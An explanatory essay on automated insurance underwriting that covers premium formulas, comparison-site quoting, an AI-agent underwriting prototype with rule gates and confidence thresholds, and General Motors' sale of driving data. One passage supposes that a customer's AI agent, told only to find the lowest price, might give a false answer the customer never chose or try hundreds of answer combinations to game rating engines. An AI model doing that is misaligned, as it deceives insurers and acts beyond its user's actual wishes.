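# Insurance underwriting by machines dealing with machines, and the loss of human oversight

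## What underwriters do and what changes when they are removed

Insurance underwriting means deciding whether to insure a risk and on what terms. The risk may be that a motorist will crash in the next year, a diabetic will die or a factory will burn down. Traditionally, a human underwriter read the application, asked for any missing information, and then accepted the application, refused it or changed the terms. Insurers now give much of this work to software. The European Union's insurance authority reported in August 2025 that insurers were already using more AI across their business, including in pricing and underwriting (EIOPA, 2025).

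Insurers can process applications for simple products from receipt to final decision without human involvement, which they call straight-through processing. A rating engine is the software that turns facts about an applicant into a premium or a refusal, and it often gets those facts from another company's system. A decision is machine-to-machine when one organisation's software reaches it by responding to another organisation's software and no person acts on the individual case. Such a decision leaves out parts of the underwriter's job other than calculating the premium.

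### Building a premium

An insurer has to set a price before it knows what a policy will cost, whereas a manufacturer usually knows what a product cost before selling it. Werner and Modlin's *Basic Ratemaking*, a Casualty Actuarial Society textbook, therefore treats every part of the price as an estimate. The premium has to cover expected claims, the cost of handling them, the insurer's other expenses, and a profit. Actuaries usually start with past claims and adjust them for inflation, changes in the law and changes in the mix of customers.

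The estimate starts from two numbers, the claim frequency (how many claims each insured car produces a year) and the average claim size. Their product is the risk premium, the expected cost of claims on one policy before expenses and profit.

Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 similar cars for a year and expects 50 claims, which cost €4,000 each on average, handling included. The frequency is 0.05 and the risk premium is 0.05 × €4,000, or €200 a car. Some expenses are the same for every policy, say €30 for administration. Others, such as sales commission and premium tax, rise with the premium, say 15% of it, and the insurer wants a profit of 5%. Because those percentages apply to the final premium, the insurer has to divide by what remains, as in the simplified formula in Open Actuarial Textbooks' *Premium Foundations*:

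$$\text{premium} = \frac{\text{risk premium} + \text{fixed expenses}}{1 - \text{variable expense rate} - \text{profit rate}} = \frac{200 + 30}{1 - 0.15 - 0.05} = 287.50$$

The expected loss ratio, which is claims divided by premiums, is 200/287.50, or about 70%.

The customer may never be quoted that €287.50. IRMI's *The Evolution of Commercial Insurance Pricing* notes that the final premium in business insurance depends on market conditions as well as on the risk. *AI governance principles* (2021), by an EIOPA expert group, describes the consumer version. Some insurers move the calculated premium towards the market price, then adjust it further using estimates of how likely a customer is to leave, how much the customer would tolerate paying, or what a rival would charge at that moment. Mullins, Holland and Cunneen (2021), in *Creating ethics guidelines for artificial intelligence and big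 data analytics customers*, call this non-risk pricing and count it among the trade's ethical problems. The practice is older than the software, since insurers have long let agents and brokers give discounts at their discretion.

The adjustment looks small but matters a good deal. If a rival quotes €270 and the insurer drops its price to €269, it pays €40.35 in commission and tax and expects to spend €230 on claims and administration, so it expects to lose €1.35 on the policy. A person or a machine has to decide whether the sale is worth making.

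### What the underwriter adds

Every figure in the formula describes a group of drivers, and none shows whether a particular applicant belongs in that group. Suppose one of the thousand drivers delivers restaurant meals every evening, and the application form has no question about it. If her true claim frequency is 0.10, her risk premium is €400 and the same formula gives €537.50. She pays €287.50 even though the calculation contains no error.

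An underwriter reading an application might notice that a courier has given an office worker's mileage, and phone her to check. *Underwriting 2.0*, by Rushing, Russell and Piperdy, describes similar work in life and health insurance. Many applicants do not fit neatly into a risk category, so underwriters need skill and experience to resolve conflicting medical evidence, fill gaps in the data, and spot signs of fraud or antiselection (the tendency of people who know they are bad risks to buy more cover). They also have to consider factors outside the file, such as competitors' behaviour and future improvements in mortality.

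Once underwriters understand the case, they can decide more than the price. For individually rated business risks, IRMI describes the central question as whether the insurer will accept the risk and, if so, under what limits and price. The underwriter can refuse cover, or offer it to the driver with a larger deductible (the part of each loss that the customer bears), a lower maximum payout, or an exclusion for delivery work. A broker can argue back. The underwriter's name is on the file, so a manager, an auditor or an unhappy customer knows whom to ask.

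The list above comes from practitioners. Rushing and colleagues work for RGA, a reinsurer (a company that insures insurers), and they describe what underwriters do without measuring how well they do it. They also expect machines to match or beat underwriters on some risks before long. Researchers have measured the errors that human underwriters make, so the list describes what the job makes possible, and a given underwriter may not do it.

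### Four arrangements that go by one name

People use "automated underwriting" for at least four arrangements, and the delivery driver fares differently in each.

The oldest is the fixed rate table, which insurers call a rating manual and which contains the rules for classifying a risk and calculating its premium. Werner and Modlin recount that the earliest manuals gave only general guidance to whoever set the premium, while some current ones are extremely complex and many are electronic. The driver pays more only if the table has a line for delivery work, and the table stays the same until somebody at the insurer changes it. Life insurers have used rule-based systems since the 1990s, and Rushing and colleagues put the early ones at tens of thousands of hand-coded rules. Much automatic underwriting therefore predates what people now call AI. The *Snapshot Paper* (2019), an independent report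 on the UK government's website, points out that insurers were also using statistical models to price risks long before the current wave. In its *Application Paper on the supervision of artificial intelligence* (2025), the International Association of Insurance Supervisors (IAIS) sees no clear line between AI and other software, but it treats autonomy and the capacity to adapt after deployment as the features that set AI apart from traditional models.

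Other models assist an underwriter, who still makes the decision and answers for it. They extract the important facts from hundreds of pages of medical reports, or sort incoming cases by difficulty and send each to a suitable underwriter. In the driver's case, a model might flag the odd mileage, and a human would make the phone call. But the underwriter now sees the case partly through a summary and is likely to miss whatever it omits.

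EIOPA accepts that a system's pricing and underwriting output can take effect immediately, without staff involvement, once the insurer has designed and tested the system. People do their work before that point, and afterwards they monitor the system, keep records and handle complaints. In insurance against business customers who fail to pay, thousands of automated decisions occur daily, according to ICISA's *Understanding the Implications of Europe's Latest AI Regulatory Guidance for Credit Insurance*.

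In the remaining arrangement, a model decides in response to another firm's software. The insurer's engine might ask the driver almost nothing and request her details from a data company instead. The *Snapshot Paper* describes an early example, Aviva's Ask It Never initiative, which aimed to ask customers fewer questions by collecting data from third parties in the background. Rushing and colleagues go further and imagine insurers handing some or all of risk assessment to outside specialists, much as banks rely on credit-scoring firms. Suppose the data company's record has nothing about deliveries. The staff who compiled it never saw the price, and the insurer's staff who built the engine never saw the record, so the omission could go unnoticed even if both systems work exactly to specification.

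IAIS lists the extent of human involvement in the final decision and the insurer's reliance on outside suppliers as separate criteria for judging how risky an AI system is. An insurer could do badly only on the first by building its own fully automatic engine, or only on the second by giving its underwriters a score bought from a supplier. A machine-to-machine decision does badly on both. IAIS also warns that third-party systems often come with limited access to the code and to the source of the training data, which makes human oversight less effective. It suggests that insurers consider automatic checks on inputs and outputs, and kill switches that stop the system under conditions set in advance.

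### In the loop and on the loop

"Human in the loop" means that a person must approve each decision, or each decision of a given kind, before it takes effect. "Human on the loop" means that a person watches the system's results and can intervene, but does not approve each case. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly describes people in the loop as part of the system's working cycle, and people on the loop as supervisors who step in only when necessary.

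Official documents use these terms more loosely. The European Commission's expert group on AI defined human in the loop in 2019 as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle", as quoted in Kramer Levin's *European Commission Issues Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. A firm could arguably meet that definition by having a stop button, even if nobody ever pressed it. EIOPA's 2021 principles group both phrases under "human oversight". An insurer that claims to keep a human in the loop may therefore mean that an underwriter signs every policy, or that an analyst looks at a chart once a month.

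For pricing, EIOPA's advice mostly describes people on the loop. EIOPA wants proportionally more challenge and oversight for pricing and underwriting than for other uses of AI, but it asks staff to design, calibrate, test and monitor the system. It also recommends guardrails that limit how far the system can change or decide something before an employee checks it. It discusses having a person approve the output before it takes effect mainly for claims, when the amount is large or fraud is suspected.

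An underwriter in the loop would have the driver's application to read, whereas an analyst on the loop has the results for 1,000 cars. Her evening job raises the expected number of claims in those results from 50 to 50.05, which is too small a change for the analyst to find her. This kind of oversight is still useful because the analyst can see patterns that no reader of single files would see, such as a gradual rise in premiums for one vulnerable group.

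### Accountability and the power to override

Swiss Re's *Overcoming hurdles in automated underwriting* (2022) warns that automation will obscure individual accountability. In the past, a person might have held a specific role with responsibilities attached. As reliance on algorithms grows, it becomes harder to tell whether the algorithm, the company that ordered it or the person who used it is responsible for a mistake. Swiss Re concludes that insurers and reinsurers must make sure people still have the skill and the ability to override machines' decisions, and to do the complex underwriting that automation is not yet fit to do.

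Underwriters can keep the ability to override software but lose the skill, or the reverse. The ability requires someone to have the authority to stop a policy and the chance to do so before the software binds it (commits the insurer to the cover). The skill depends on practice. Underwriters presumably learn to recognise an odd application by reading many ordinary ones, which insurers automate first. Swiss Re offers no method for maintaining the skill. When a data company's software is also involved, the insurer can overrule its own engine, but the data company's record stays unchanged and available for the next request.

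The cases Swiss Re cites come from outside insurance. In the Dutch benefits scandal, the state wronged thousands of families. In Britain, bugs in the Post Office's Horizon accounting software led to the conviction of innocent postmasters. These cases show how much harm can follow when an institution trusts a system over the people it affects, but not how often this happens in underwriting, and Swiss Re gives no figure. Swiss Re offers a reasoned warning, and it also welcomes automation in the same text.

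Speed is the obvious reason to remove underwriters. The *Snapshot Paper* reports that by 2019 the American insurer Lemonade claimed its chatbot could provide a personalised policy in 90 seconds. No underwriter can read and approve files at anything like that pace. The demand for speed also puts pressure on the people who remain. EIOPA reports that some firms may consider automating parts of model governance (the duties, limits, records and checks by which a firm controls its systems), including sign-off, so that manual oversight does not hold them back in the market. That would remove people from overseeing the systems as well as from making underwriting decisions.

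Cost is another reason for automation. Swiss Re writes that automation may lower costs and so widen access to insurance, and that it may allow more complex models and better estimates of future claims. The *Snapshot Paper* says that automation could lower premiums.

Defenders of human underwriters have the most trouble with the argument about consistency. EIOPA reasons that customers with similar risks should pay similar prices and that automation helps with this, so letting staff decide an individual consumer's price may not be sensible and might even be ethically worse. Two underwriters can set different premiums from the same file, and the customer has no way of knowing whether they got the higher one. Swiss Re also concedes that humans have biases.

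This argument is persuasive about price, but it doesn't cover the delivery driver, who doesn't need a special price. She needs someone to ask whether she makes deliveries. Once she answers, the insurer can use the formula to charge her the same way as every other courier. An insurer can add that question to the form, but only after someone there notices that couriers are buying ordinary policies.

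## How a policy is quoted and agreed without a person

In Britain, the delivery driver would probably look for cover on a price comparison website, which sends one customer's details to many insurers' rating engines and ranks the quotes. Chapman, a pricing specialist at the consultancy Willis Towers Watson, estimated in *Comparison shopping opportunities* (2018) that such sites played a part in around 90% of new private motor sales. That share may have changed since. The basic sequence of steps has probably changed less, though insurers can run some of the middle ones in a different order.

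### From the form to the purchase

The comparison site owns the form. The driver answers around 100 questions, and the insurers on the site price from those answers. An insurer that notices the form doesn't ask about deliveries has to persuade the site to add the question, or ask the driver later on its own website. Nobody at the site has the job of checking whether her answers make sense. Chapman describes the sites as shop windows that present prices and give no advice, and says they avoided regulation by taking care not to look like advisers.

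In earlier ways of buying insurance, a person heard the customer's answers. Before 1995, by Chapman's account, customers mostly dealt with agents and high-street intermediaries, who could influence how the insurer saw a risk and so could help or hinder fraud. Then came telephone sales, when a customer comparing prices might make five calls of eight minutes each.

Once the driver submits the form, the site's software puts her answers into a message in XML, a text format that labels each item so that another computer can read it. The site sends the message to as many as 150 brands, some of which belong to the same insurance group and some of which are intermediaries rather than insurers. Both the site and the recipients can keep the message, so it is the natural record of what the driver declared. If underwriters spent even five minutes on each of 150 requests, selling one policy would take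 twelve and a half hours of skilled work.

Each insurer's system then looks up the driver. According to Chapman, it checks a register of past claims, the licensing agency's record of convictions, credit and identity data, and the identity of the device she is using. Other organisations own most of these sources, so the insurer sees only a reply, not the full file. The insurer needs to store that reply because the same database may return a different one next month. An error in the reply directly affects the decision.

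Insurers added many of these checks because customers had learned to experiment with their answers. Chapman lists quotes for a 24-year-old in London with one previous claim. Correct answers gave a price of £3,425, and leaving out the claim cut it to £2,960. Presenting a 51-year-old parent as the main driver, which insurers call fronting, and claiming five years' no-claims discount brought it down to £1,026. Adding the parent's garage and address cut it to £435, or 13% of the correct premium. A telephone agent who heard one caller give several versions might have become suspicious, but a rating engine handles each version as a new request unless the insurer can link them, for example by device. Chapman estimated that insurers lost 5 to 10% more premium to application fraud on the sites than over the phone.

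The insurer also writes the acceptance rules. A typical set might refuse drivers with several recent convictions, accept most of the rest, and refer unusual cases to an underwriter. Referral hardly works on a comparison site, because the site sets a time limit for the reply and an underwriter cannot read a case within it. Chapman reports that "underwriter referrals effectively became declines". The rules may still refer unusual applicants to a person, but in practice those applicants get no quote. The driver is unlikely to notice one missing brand in a long list.

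If she passes the rules, the insurer's risk model estimates her risk premium, and its pricing software turns that into a quote. Staff chose the rating factors and set limits on any commercial adjustment before her request arrived. According to Chapman, price changes used to be made in monthly or weekly slots, but staff can now make them during the day. This lets them correct a bad price quickly, but it also makes it harder to work out later why a customer got a particular quote. The insurer would need her request, the database replies, and the rules and prices in force at that minute.

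The price goes back to the site, whose software ranks the quotes. Around 60% of sales went to the cheapest quote, so a small change in one engine's price can decide which insurer the driver chooses. Insurers build their pricing around this competition. Only the site automatically receives every brand's price, and insurers negotiate for access to its data to see what their competitors charge.

The driver clicks through to the chosen brand's own website, where she may see offers of extra cover. She pays, the insurer's policy system binds the cover, and the comparison site collects a fixed fee. An employee could step in more easily here than at any earlier point, because the comparison site's timer has stopped. The insurer could ask about deliveries before the sale or check documents after it. But the driver chose it largely for the price, and one more question might send her back to the next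 brand on the list.

### A pipeline of AI agents

Car insurance suits this chain because the applicant types facts into labelled fields. A business often applies with PDFs and emails, and someone at the insurer has to find the facts in them before a rating engine can run. Singh and Bhowmick (2026), in *Governing the Edge*, tried to give that work to AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out a task and can call other software for information. They cite a McKinsey estimate that administrative work takes 30 to 40% of an underwriter's time in many lines of commercial insurance.

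Their system has thirteen nodes, ten of which can call a language model. One agent cleans up the documents and another extracts the fields of a standard American application form. Three more assess the property or vehicle fleet, the location or drivers, and the business, and another merges their scores. A compliance agent then checks the submission against ten underwriting rules. If it passes, two agents look for gaps in the cover and propose a premium range, and another writes up the reasons. Models on the insurer's own machines handle the documents and names, while cloud models receive only anonymised results.

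Singh and Bhowmick check the rules before pricing, rather than at the end as many pipelines do. Compliance is a condition on the connection between two nodes, so a submission that fails never reaches the pricing agent. Six of the ten rules are hard stops, triggered for example by a fleet of more than 20 vehicles or a driver with two or more major violations in three years. Ordinary code applies these rules, so the result does not depend on a language model's judgment. The other four produce warnings, which lower a confidence score without stopping the case.

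That score decides whether a person sees a submission that has passed the rules. It has three parts, labelled intra-agent, inter-agent and governance, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

$$\text{confidence} = 0.40 \times \text{intra-agent} + 0.35 \times \text{inter-agent} + 0.25 \times \text{governance}$$

Suppose the three parts are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. The weighted total is 0.79, below the threshold of 0.80, so the case goes to an underwriter. If the governance part rises to 0.65, the total is just over 0.80 and the system makes the final decision without a person. Whoever chooses the weights and the threshold therefore decides how many files underwriters read. Singh and Bhowmick contrast their approach with an earlier system by Roy and Singh, in which one model checks another's output for faults and a person is still involved in binding the cover.

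Singh and Bhowmick work through one case in full, in which Speedy Couriers, an invented Chicago firm, wants cover for three vans. Its principal driver has a drunk-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident within three years. The intake agent extracted a count of three violations, the code compared it with the limit, and the system sent the file to a human underwriter with a recommendation to decline. This took 197.5 seconds, and the pricing agent never ran. When the researchers gave the whole submission to a single language model in one prompt, the model missed the violations, which were in a free-text history, and quoted $5,200.

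The rule worked because the application disclosed the violations. The prototype had no live connection to motor vehicle records or any other outside source. It used stand-ins that returned synthetic data, and the hard-stop rules did not read that data. A driver who left the violations off the application would have got past this rule. Singh and Bhowmick plan to make the rules use verified records.

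They also compared three systems on 20 invented submissions, for which one expert had set the right answers. The table gives the number of correct decisions.

| Type of case | Single prompt | Agents, rules checked last | Agents, rules between steps |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Straightforward approval | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Warning | 3 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Hard stop | 5 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
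| Low confidence | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| All cases | 15 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

The new design caught every hard stop but did slightly worse than the single prompt on the cases that called for judgment. It got two of the four low-confidence cases wrong, where the decision to involve an underwriter matters most. Singh and Bhowmick caution that differences of a case or two prove little. The perfect score on hard stops needs the same caution. The code always applies the rule correctly to the number it receives, but a language model has to extract that number from the documents. If the model misread 40% of applications, it would still have about a 5% chance (0.6⁶) of reading all six hard-stop cases correctly.

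The size of the time saving is also uncertain. The system averaged 268.8 seconds per submission, against about 40 minutes by hand. The 40 minutes is a published benchmark, since nobody timed underwriters on these cases, and the manual times the paper lists for separate tasks add up to between 64 and 104 minutes. The single prompt took 6.4 seconds. Singh and Bhowmick have shown that a firm can build hard rules into a chain of agents so that later agents cannot bypass them, but they have not tested the chain on live business, where the documents are messier and some applicants lie.

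### How far automation has gone

In 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the association of US state insurance regulators, surveyed life insurers about their use of AI. Its *Life Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* sorts models by their role in decisions. This is more useful than asking only whether an insurer uses AI, because a yes could refer to a system that sells policies or one that summarises emails. "Automation" means the model runs without human intervention. In "augmentation" the model suggests an answer to a person, who makes the decision, and in "support" it supplies information without suggesting an answer. The figures below count models.

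| Use of the model | Automation | Augmentation | Support | Other |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reducing the time to issue a policy | 32 | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Automated approval or denial | 29 | 11 | 4 | 10 |
| Assigning a risk class | 29 | 6 | 3 | 10 |
| Input to non-automated approval or denial | 11 | 8 | 11 | 8 |
| Setting pricing assumptions | 5 | 24 | 17 | 1 |

About 60% of the models that assign applicants to a risk class work without a person, compared with 11% of those that help set pricing assumptions. This makes sense because an insurer sets a mortality assumption once for thousands of policies, so an actuary has time to consider the model's suggestion. The insurer has to assign a risk class to every applicant, so it leaves more of these individual decisions to software.

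Companies may have read the table's labels differently, since eleven models appear under "automation" even though they feed decisions that the survey calls non-automated. Some of the models were still in research, although 29 of the 34 companies that gave a stage for automated approval or denial had reached production. The table also counts models, so it doesn't show how many applicants got a decision without a person. NAIC asked 94 companies whether they tracked policies issued using AI separately from those that went through full underwriting, and 55 said no, but its staff thought it highly likely that companies were keeping track by other means.

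Only 34% of life insurers in the survey reported using AI in underwriting, according to a summary on Mondaq, a legal news site.

The available figures for car and home insurance show insurers' interest in AI more than how much they let it decide. *Artificial Intelligence and Insurance Regulation* (Cole, Fier and Marzen, 2026) compiles NAIC's surveys. In 2021, 40% of car insurers were using, planning or exploring AI for rating, and 31% for underwriting. In 2023, 46% of home insurers were doing so for rating, and 62% for underwriting. The paper also reports that car insurers use AI, or plan to, to automate approvals and denials.

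These percentages probably understate how much software decides. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) points out that both surveys left out generalised linear models, the standard statistical formulas insurers have long used to price car and home insurance. An insurer could use such a formula to quote and bind every car policy online, with nobody reading an application, and correctly report that it used no AI. The life survey included these formulas, so its figures are not comparable with the others.

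NAIC (2025) announced that 84% of health insurers were using AI in some capacity, but this figure does not measure automated pricing. Humphreys, who led the survey work, reports that none had put an AI model into production to calculate the factors in a customer's rate. Most of the companies looking into it were still at the research stage.

EIOPA's *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) covers newer software that produces text and other content. The European authority received answers from 347 insurers that together account for an estimated 80% of EU premiums and are spread across 25 countries, according to iason's *EIOPA Survey on Generative AI Shows Swift But Cautious Adoption* (2026). Nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, but most were still at the proof-of-concept stage. EIOPA's announcement lists underwriting assistants among the internal uses, which made up 64% of all uses.

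Agents were rarer still, making up 84 of 957 reported uses, or about 9%, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). Most were in early development. Insurers expected wider use within three to five years, including in underwriting. In *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026), the lawyers Mitton and Smith summarise the same results and write that a human in the loop "remains a core principle".

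That finding applies only to generative AI. An insurer that gave some of the survey's most cautious answers may require a person to check every document its language model drafts, yet still sell car policies through an older rating engine with no person involved.

### Agents that act for customers

DLA Piper counts 84 agent projects, of which 49 deal with customers, mainly as more autonomous chatbots and voicebots. Some simple ones are in production, such as chatbots that give information about claims. But 75% of customer-facing uses of generative AI are still proofs of concept, according to a newsletter by Lehtmets. Mitton and Smith also found that insurers had little appetite for letting agents do customer-facing work.

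All of these systems belong to insurers. The surveys of insurers cover only the insurers' own software, not the agents that customers might use to fill in forms and collect quotes. They therefore do not show how many quote requests already come from such agents, or how many of those requests end in a purchase.

Such an agent would remove the applicant from the first step of the chain, where she still reads the questions herself. The delivery driver's agent might take her occupation from an old profile and estimate her mileage from last year's policy. The insurer would receive a complete form and could not tell which answers she had seen. The agent could also repeat Chapman's experiment with far more combinations than a person would have the patience to try. If the driver had told it only to find the lowest price, it might settle on a false answer that she never chose to give.

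## Data supplied by other firms' machines

An insurer worried about false answers can get facts from sources other than the applicant. A connected car, which has its own internet link, can record how far, how fast and at what hours someone drives, so the insurer doesn't have to trust the driver's mileage estimate. A trip log might have revealed the delivery driver's evening work, which her application form didn't cover. But an insurer using this data relies on the carmaker to record the trips correctly and on a data company to match them to the right person. General Motors (GM) sold American drivers' data through such a chain for years, and the legal cases that followed describe it in detail.

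### From a General Motors car to a premium

GM sells Chevrolet, GMC, Cadillac and Buick cars with OnStar, a connected service that can summon help after a crash. It offered an OnStar feature called Smart Driver, which it presented as a way for drivers to assess their own driving. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, investigated where the data went. The FTC's account is a set of allegations that GM neither admitted nor denied when it settled.

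According to the FTC's *Complaint*, issued in January 2026, software in GM cars started when the driver switched on the ignition. It recorded events such as hard braking, hard acceleration and speeds over 80 miles per hour, along with the time, location and vehicle identification number. When the trip ended, the car sent the data to GM, which passed some of it on to other companies. GM had agreed to supply driving data to Verisk in December 2016 and to LexisNexis Risk Solutions in August 2019. Both are consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on individuals and sell them to businesses such as insurers. They used the vehicle number to link each event to a person, and their reports typically covered six months.

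*Automakers Are Sharing Consumers’ Driving Behavior With Insurance Companies* (Hill, New York Times, March 2024) describes the LexisNexis file on Kenn Dahl, who drove a leased Chevrolet Bolt near Seattle and had never been responsible for an accident. His insurance cost rose by 21% in 2022, and an insurance agent told him that his LexisNexis report was a factor. He asked for the report and received 258 pages, more than half of which listed the 640 trips he or his wife had made in the previous six months. On one June morning the car had covered 7.33 miles in 18 minutes, with two rapid accelerations and two incidents of hard braking. LexisNexis told Hill that it used the driving data to create a risk score, which insurers could treat as one factor among many.

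That trip averaged 24 miles per hour, which could mean city traffic. The log would look the same whether Dahl or his wife had followed the car in front too closely or a child had run into the road. An underwriter could have phoned to ask what had happened. The file Dahl received did not show where the car had been, although the FTC alleges that GM sent LexisNexis precise locations.

The log also covered two drivers. A vehicle number identifies a car, so somebody has to decide whose file the car's trips belong in. The New York Times' *How G.M. Tricked Millions of Drivers Into Being Spied On (Including Me)* (2024) describes a Bolt that the reporter and her husband owned jointly. The dealership had listed him as the primary owner, so all of the car's driving data went into his file, and her LexisNexis file had none. An insurer using his file to price his policy would also be judging her braking.

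Even a small error of this kind can affect the price. In the example of the 1,000 cars, an expected claim frequency of 0.05 led to a premium of €287.50. If the rating engine raised the frequency to 0.062, the premium would rise by 21%, to about €348. A customer who sees only the premium can't tell whether the increase came from her own driving, her husband's, or a general change in prices.

Dahl's other quotes were high too, and eight insurers had requested information about him from LexisNexis within a month. His log may have been accurate. Shopping around normally protects a customer from one underwriter's mistake, because the next underwriter looks at the case afresh, but it gives much less protection against a mistake in a file that eight insurers get from the same company.

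### What drivers knew

GM enrolled most of these drivers at the dealership. According to the FTC, the customer went through three screens. On the first, the customer accepted OnStar's terms. The second combined Smart Driver with notifications about matters such as low tyre pressure, and the customer could only accept or decline both together. The third summarised the customer's choices but listed only the notifications, so a customer who took home a printout would not have found Smart Driver on it. The FTC alleges that the consent screens never disclosed that GM would sell the data to consumer reporting agencies.

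Some customers may not have seen the screens. The Oregon Attorney General's *Oregon wins $10M in driver data case* (2026) reports that 36 attorneys general alleged that dealership employees often accepted the terms for customers without their consent. The employees' bonuses depended partly on how many people they enrolled. An insurer that later received the data would have had no way to tell whether the customer or a salesperson had accepted the terms.

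GM's own app also wrongly told over 370,000 drivers that they were not in Smart Driver while GM was collecting and selling their data. According to the Oregon Attorney General, GM later removed these drivers from the programme without telling them about the mistake, and left the copies of their data that brokers and insurers already held.

According to National Law Review's *General Motors Inks $220M Settlement Over Drivers' Data*, the states also allege that GM promised to share only anonymous driving data with insurers but sold identifiable data on every participant. GM (2025) says it created Smart Driver to promote safer driving and ended it because of customer feedback.

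The low revenue per driver helps explain why nobody checked individual records. The attorneys general say GM sold data on nearly 10.3 million drivers (Steele, *States Say GM Will Pay $220M To Settle Driver Privacy Claims*, 2026). GM earned an estimated $20 million nationwide from its sales to Verisk and LexisNexis (California Attorney General, *When It Comes to Data Privacy, Consumers Must Be in the Driver’s*, 2026). If the two figures cover roughly the same people, GM made about $2 a driver, which is probably less than it would have cost to pay an employee to phone each driver and confirm the details.

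### What happened to premiums

The FTC alleges that insurers used the reports to refuse or cancel cover and to raise premiums. One driver complained to GM, "I pay you, now you're making me pay more to my insurance company." Many drivers learned of the reports only when they received an adverse action notice, which an insurer sends to tell customers that information in such a report has counted against them.

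The complaint gives no count of the drivers who paid more and no average increase. The Oregon Attorney General reports that insurers sometimes changed a premium because of how a person drove, so some careful drivers may have paid less. Driving behaviour quite plausibly predicts crashes better than some of the facts on an application form. If so, the data may have made prices more accurate on average, even though GM obtained it without proper consent and nobody asked drivers about odd entries. The published cases don't settle this, because the authorities were investigating how GM treated its customers, not how accurate the scores were.

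GM sold the data of hundreds of thousands of Californians to the same two brokers, but the state's investigators found that no premiums there had risen as a result. They think this is probably because California bars insurers from setting rates with driving data. If so, the rule protected drivers after every earlier safeguard had failed, but it also denies careful drivers a discount based on that data.

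### What the settlements can undo

GM stopped supplying data to Verisk and LexisNexis in March 2024 and had fully withdrawn Smart Driver by the end of June. The FTC announced a proposed settlement in January 2025 and issued the final order on 13 January 2026. Its *Decision and Order* bans GM for five years from disclosing drivers' location and behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies. For the order's full 20-year term, GM must get a driver's express consent before it collects or shares such data, with exceptions for purposes such as emergencies, and each unrelated feature needs its own consent. GM cannot hide the request in a privacy policy, and it cannot make the car work worse for people who refuse unless the feature technically needs the data.

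The order does less about data that has already left GM. The company has 180 days to delete its own old records, again with exceptions, and must ask the firms that received the data to delete theirs. GM cannot share data with any of those firms again until the firm confirms that it has received the request, but GM need not wait for confirmation that the firm has deleted anything. The order doesn't require any insurer to recalculate a premium. After the five years, GM may supply data to consumer reporting agencies again if drivers expressly agree.

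In May 2026, GM also agreed to pay California $12.75 million, subject to court approval, and in October 2026 it agreed to pay $220 million to the group of 36 attorneys general. The two settlements total more than eleven times what GM reportedly earned from the two brokers, so other carmakers would have good reason to avoid the same conduct. The Iowa Attorney General (2026), who is not part of that group, has sued separately and alleges that GM collected and sold data from customers of several of its connected products. In a statement on the October settlement, reproduced in FOX 2's *GM reaches $220M settlement with Michigan, 35 other states*, GM said it is committed to being clear about what information it uses and what choices customers have.

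### Scores from photographs of roofs

Home insurers can buy a comparable judgment about a house. A vendor photographs the roof from the air, uses image-recognition software to score its condition, and sells the score to the insurer. The owner may not know about the photograph, and the underwriter may see only the score.

If a roofer replaces the tiles in May but the vendor's latest picture dates from March, the insurer could refuse to renew the policy in June because of damage that no longer exists, even if the software assessed the picture perfectly. The software could also mistake a stain or a shadow for a hole, or an address-matching error could attach the neighbour's roof to the policy. An insurer that receives only a number can't distinguish any of these errors from a roof that really is in poor condition.

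A roof is easier to check than a braking incident because it is still there. The owner can send a dated photograph or the roofer's invoice, and the insurer can send an inspector. Such evidence helps only if the insurer tells the owner that it relied on an aerial image, and if one of its employees has the authority to disregard the score. The vendor also has to correct its record, or the owner may have to dispute the same error with the next insurer.

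### When the form changes the risk

Even when the applicant supplies the facts herself, another firm may have written the questions. Suppose one comparison site asks the delivery driver for her main occupation and mileage, while a second also asks whether she uses the car for deliveries. Even if she answers both truthfully, the same rating engine could quote her €287.50 through the first site and €537.50 through the second, the premiums worked out earlier for an ordinary driver and a courier.

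The insurer has to translate each site's questions into the fields that its engine uses, which is especially risky when a site leaves a question out. If a site doesn't ask about deliveries and the software fills that field with "no", the engine will treat the "no" as the customer's answer. If the software marks the field as unknown instead, the insurer can ask the customer before she buys. Someone has to compare the forms to find the missing question, but an insurer can do this once for each version of a form instead of once for each customer.

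Chapman's cheapest quotes for the young London driver relied on lies about the main driver and the address, but applicants can also lower their quotes by choosing among truthful answers. Someone who runs a small café and cooks there could fairly describe herself as a manager or a chef, and would naturally prefer whichever is cheaper. An AI agent filling in the form for her could try every defensible combination, which for five questions with three reasonable answers each means 243 quotes. The lowest is likely to be one where the engine underestimates her risk, so the insurer can lose money on her even though neither she nor the agent has lied.

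An insurer can link a customer's quote requests and ask about any answer that changed just before the price fell. It can also replace a doubtful answer with data it buys, such as mileage recorded by the car. That makes the quote harder to manipulate, but the insurer has to trust the vendor's figure instead of the customer's.

### Checking a score without seeing the model

A vendor may refuse to reveal how it calculates a score, because rivals could copy the method and applicants could learn to game it. The insurer can still test the scores, most obviously by comparing them with its own claims data to see whether customers with worse scores claim more often.

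A score can pass that test and still be wrong about many people. Suppose a vendor labels 1,000 of an insurer's drivers as high risk. The label is right for 950 of them, who have a claim frequency of 0.10. The other 50 are ordinary drivers with a frequency of 0.05, whose files contain somebody else's trips. The insurer should expect 97.5 claims from the group, compared with 100 if every label were correct. Chance moves such a total by about ten in a typical year, so the insurer will not see the mistake in the claims. If the insurer prices the whole group at its average frequency of 0.0975, the earlier formula gives €525 each. The 50 misidentified drivers each pay €237.50 too much, while the group's loss ratio looks normal.

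Phone calls would work better here. If the insurer picked 60 of the 1,000 drivers at random and asked who drives the car and whether the listed trips look right, it would have about a 95% chance of reaching at least one of the 50, since 1 − 0.95⁶⁰ is roughly 0.95. The calls could also reveal whether customers knew that anyone was collecting their data. These checks are ordinary underwriting work applied to a sample. The insurer wouldn't need the vendor's formula, but it would need the records behind the score, and it would have to secure access to them in the contract before it started buying.

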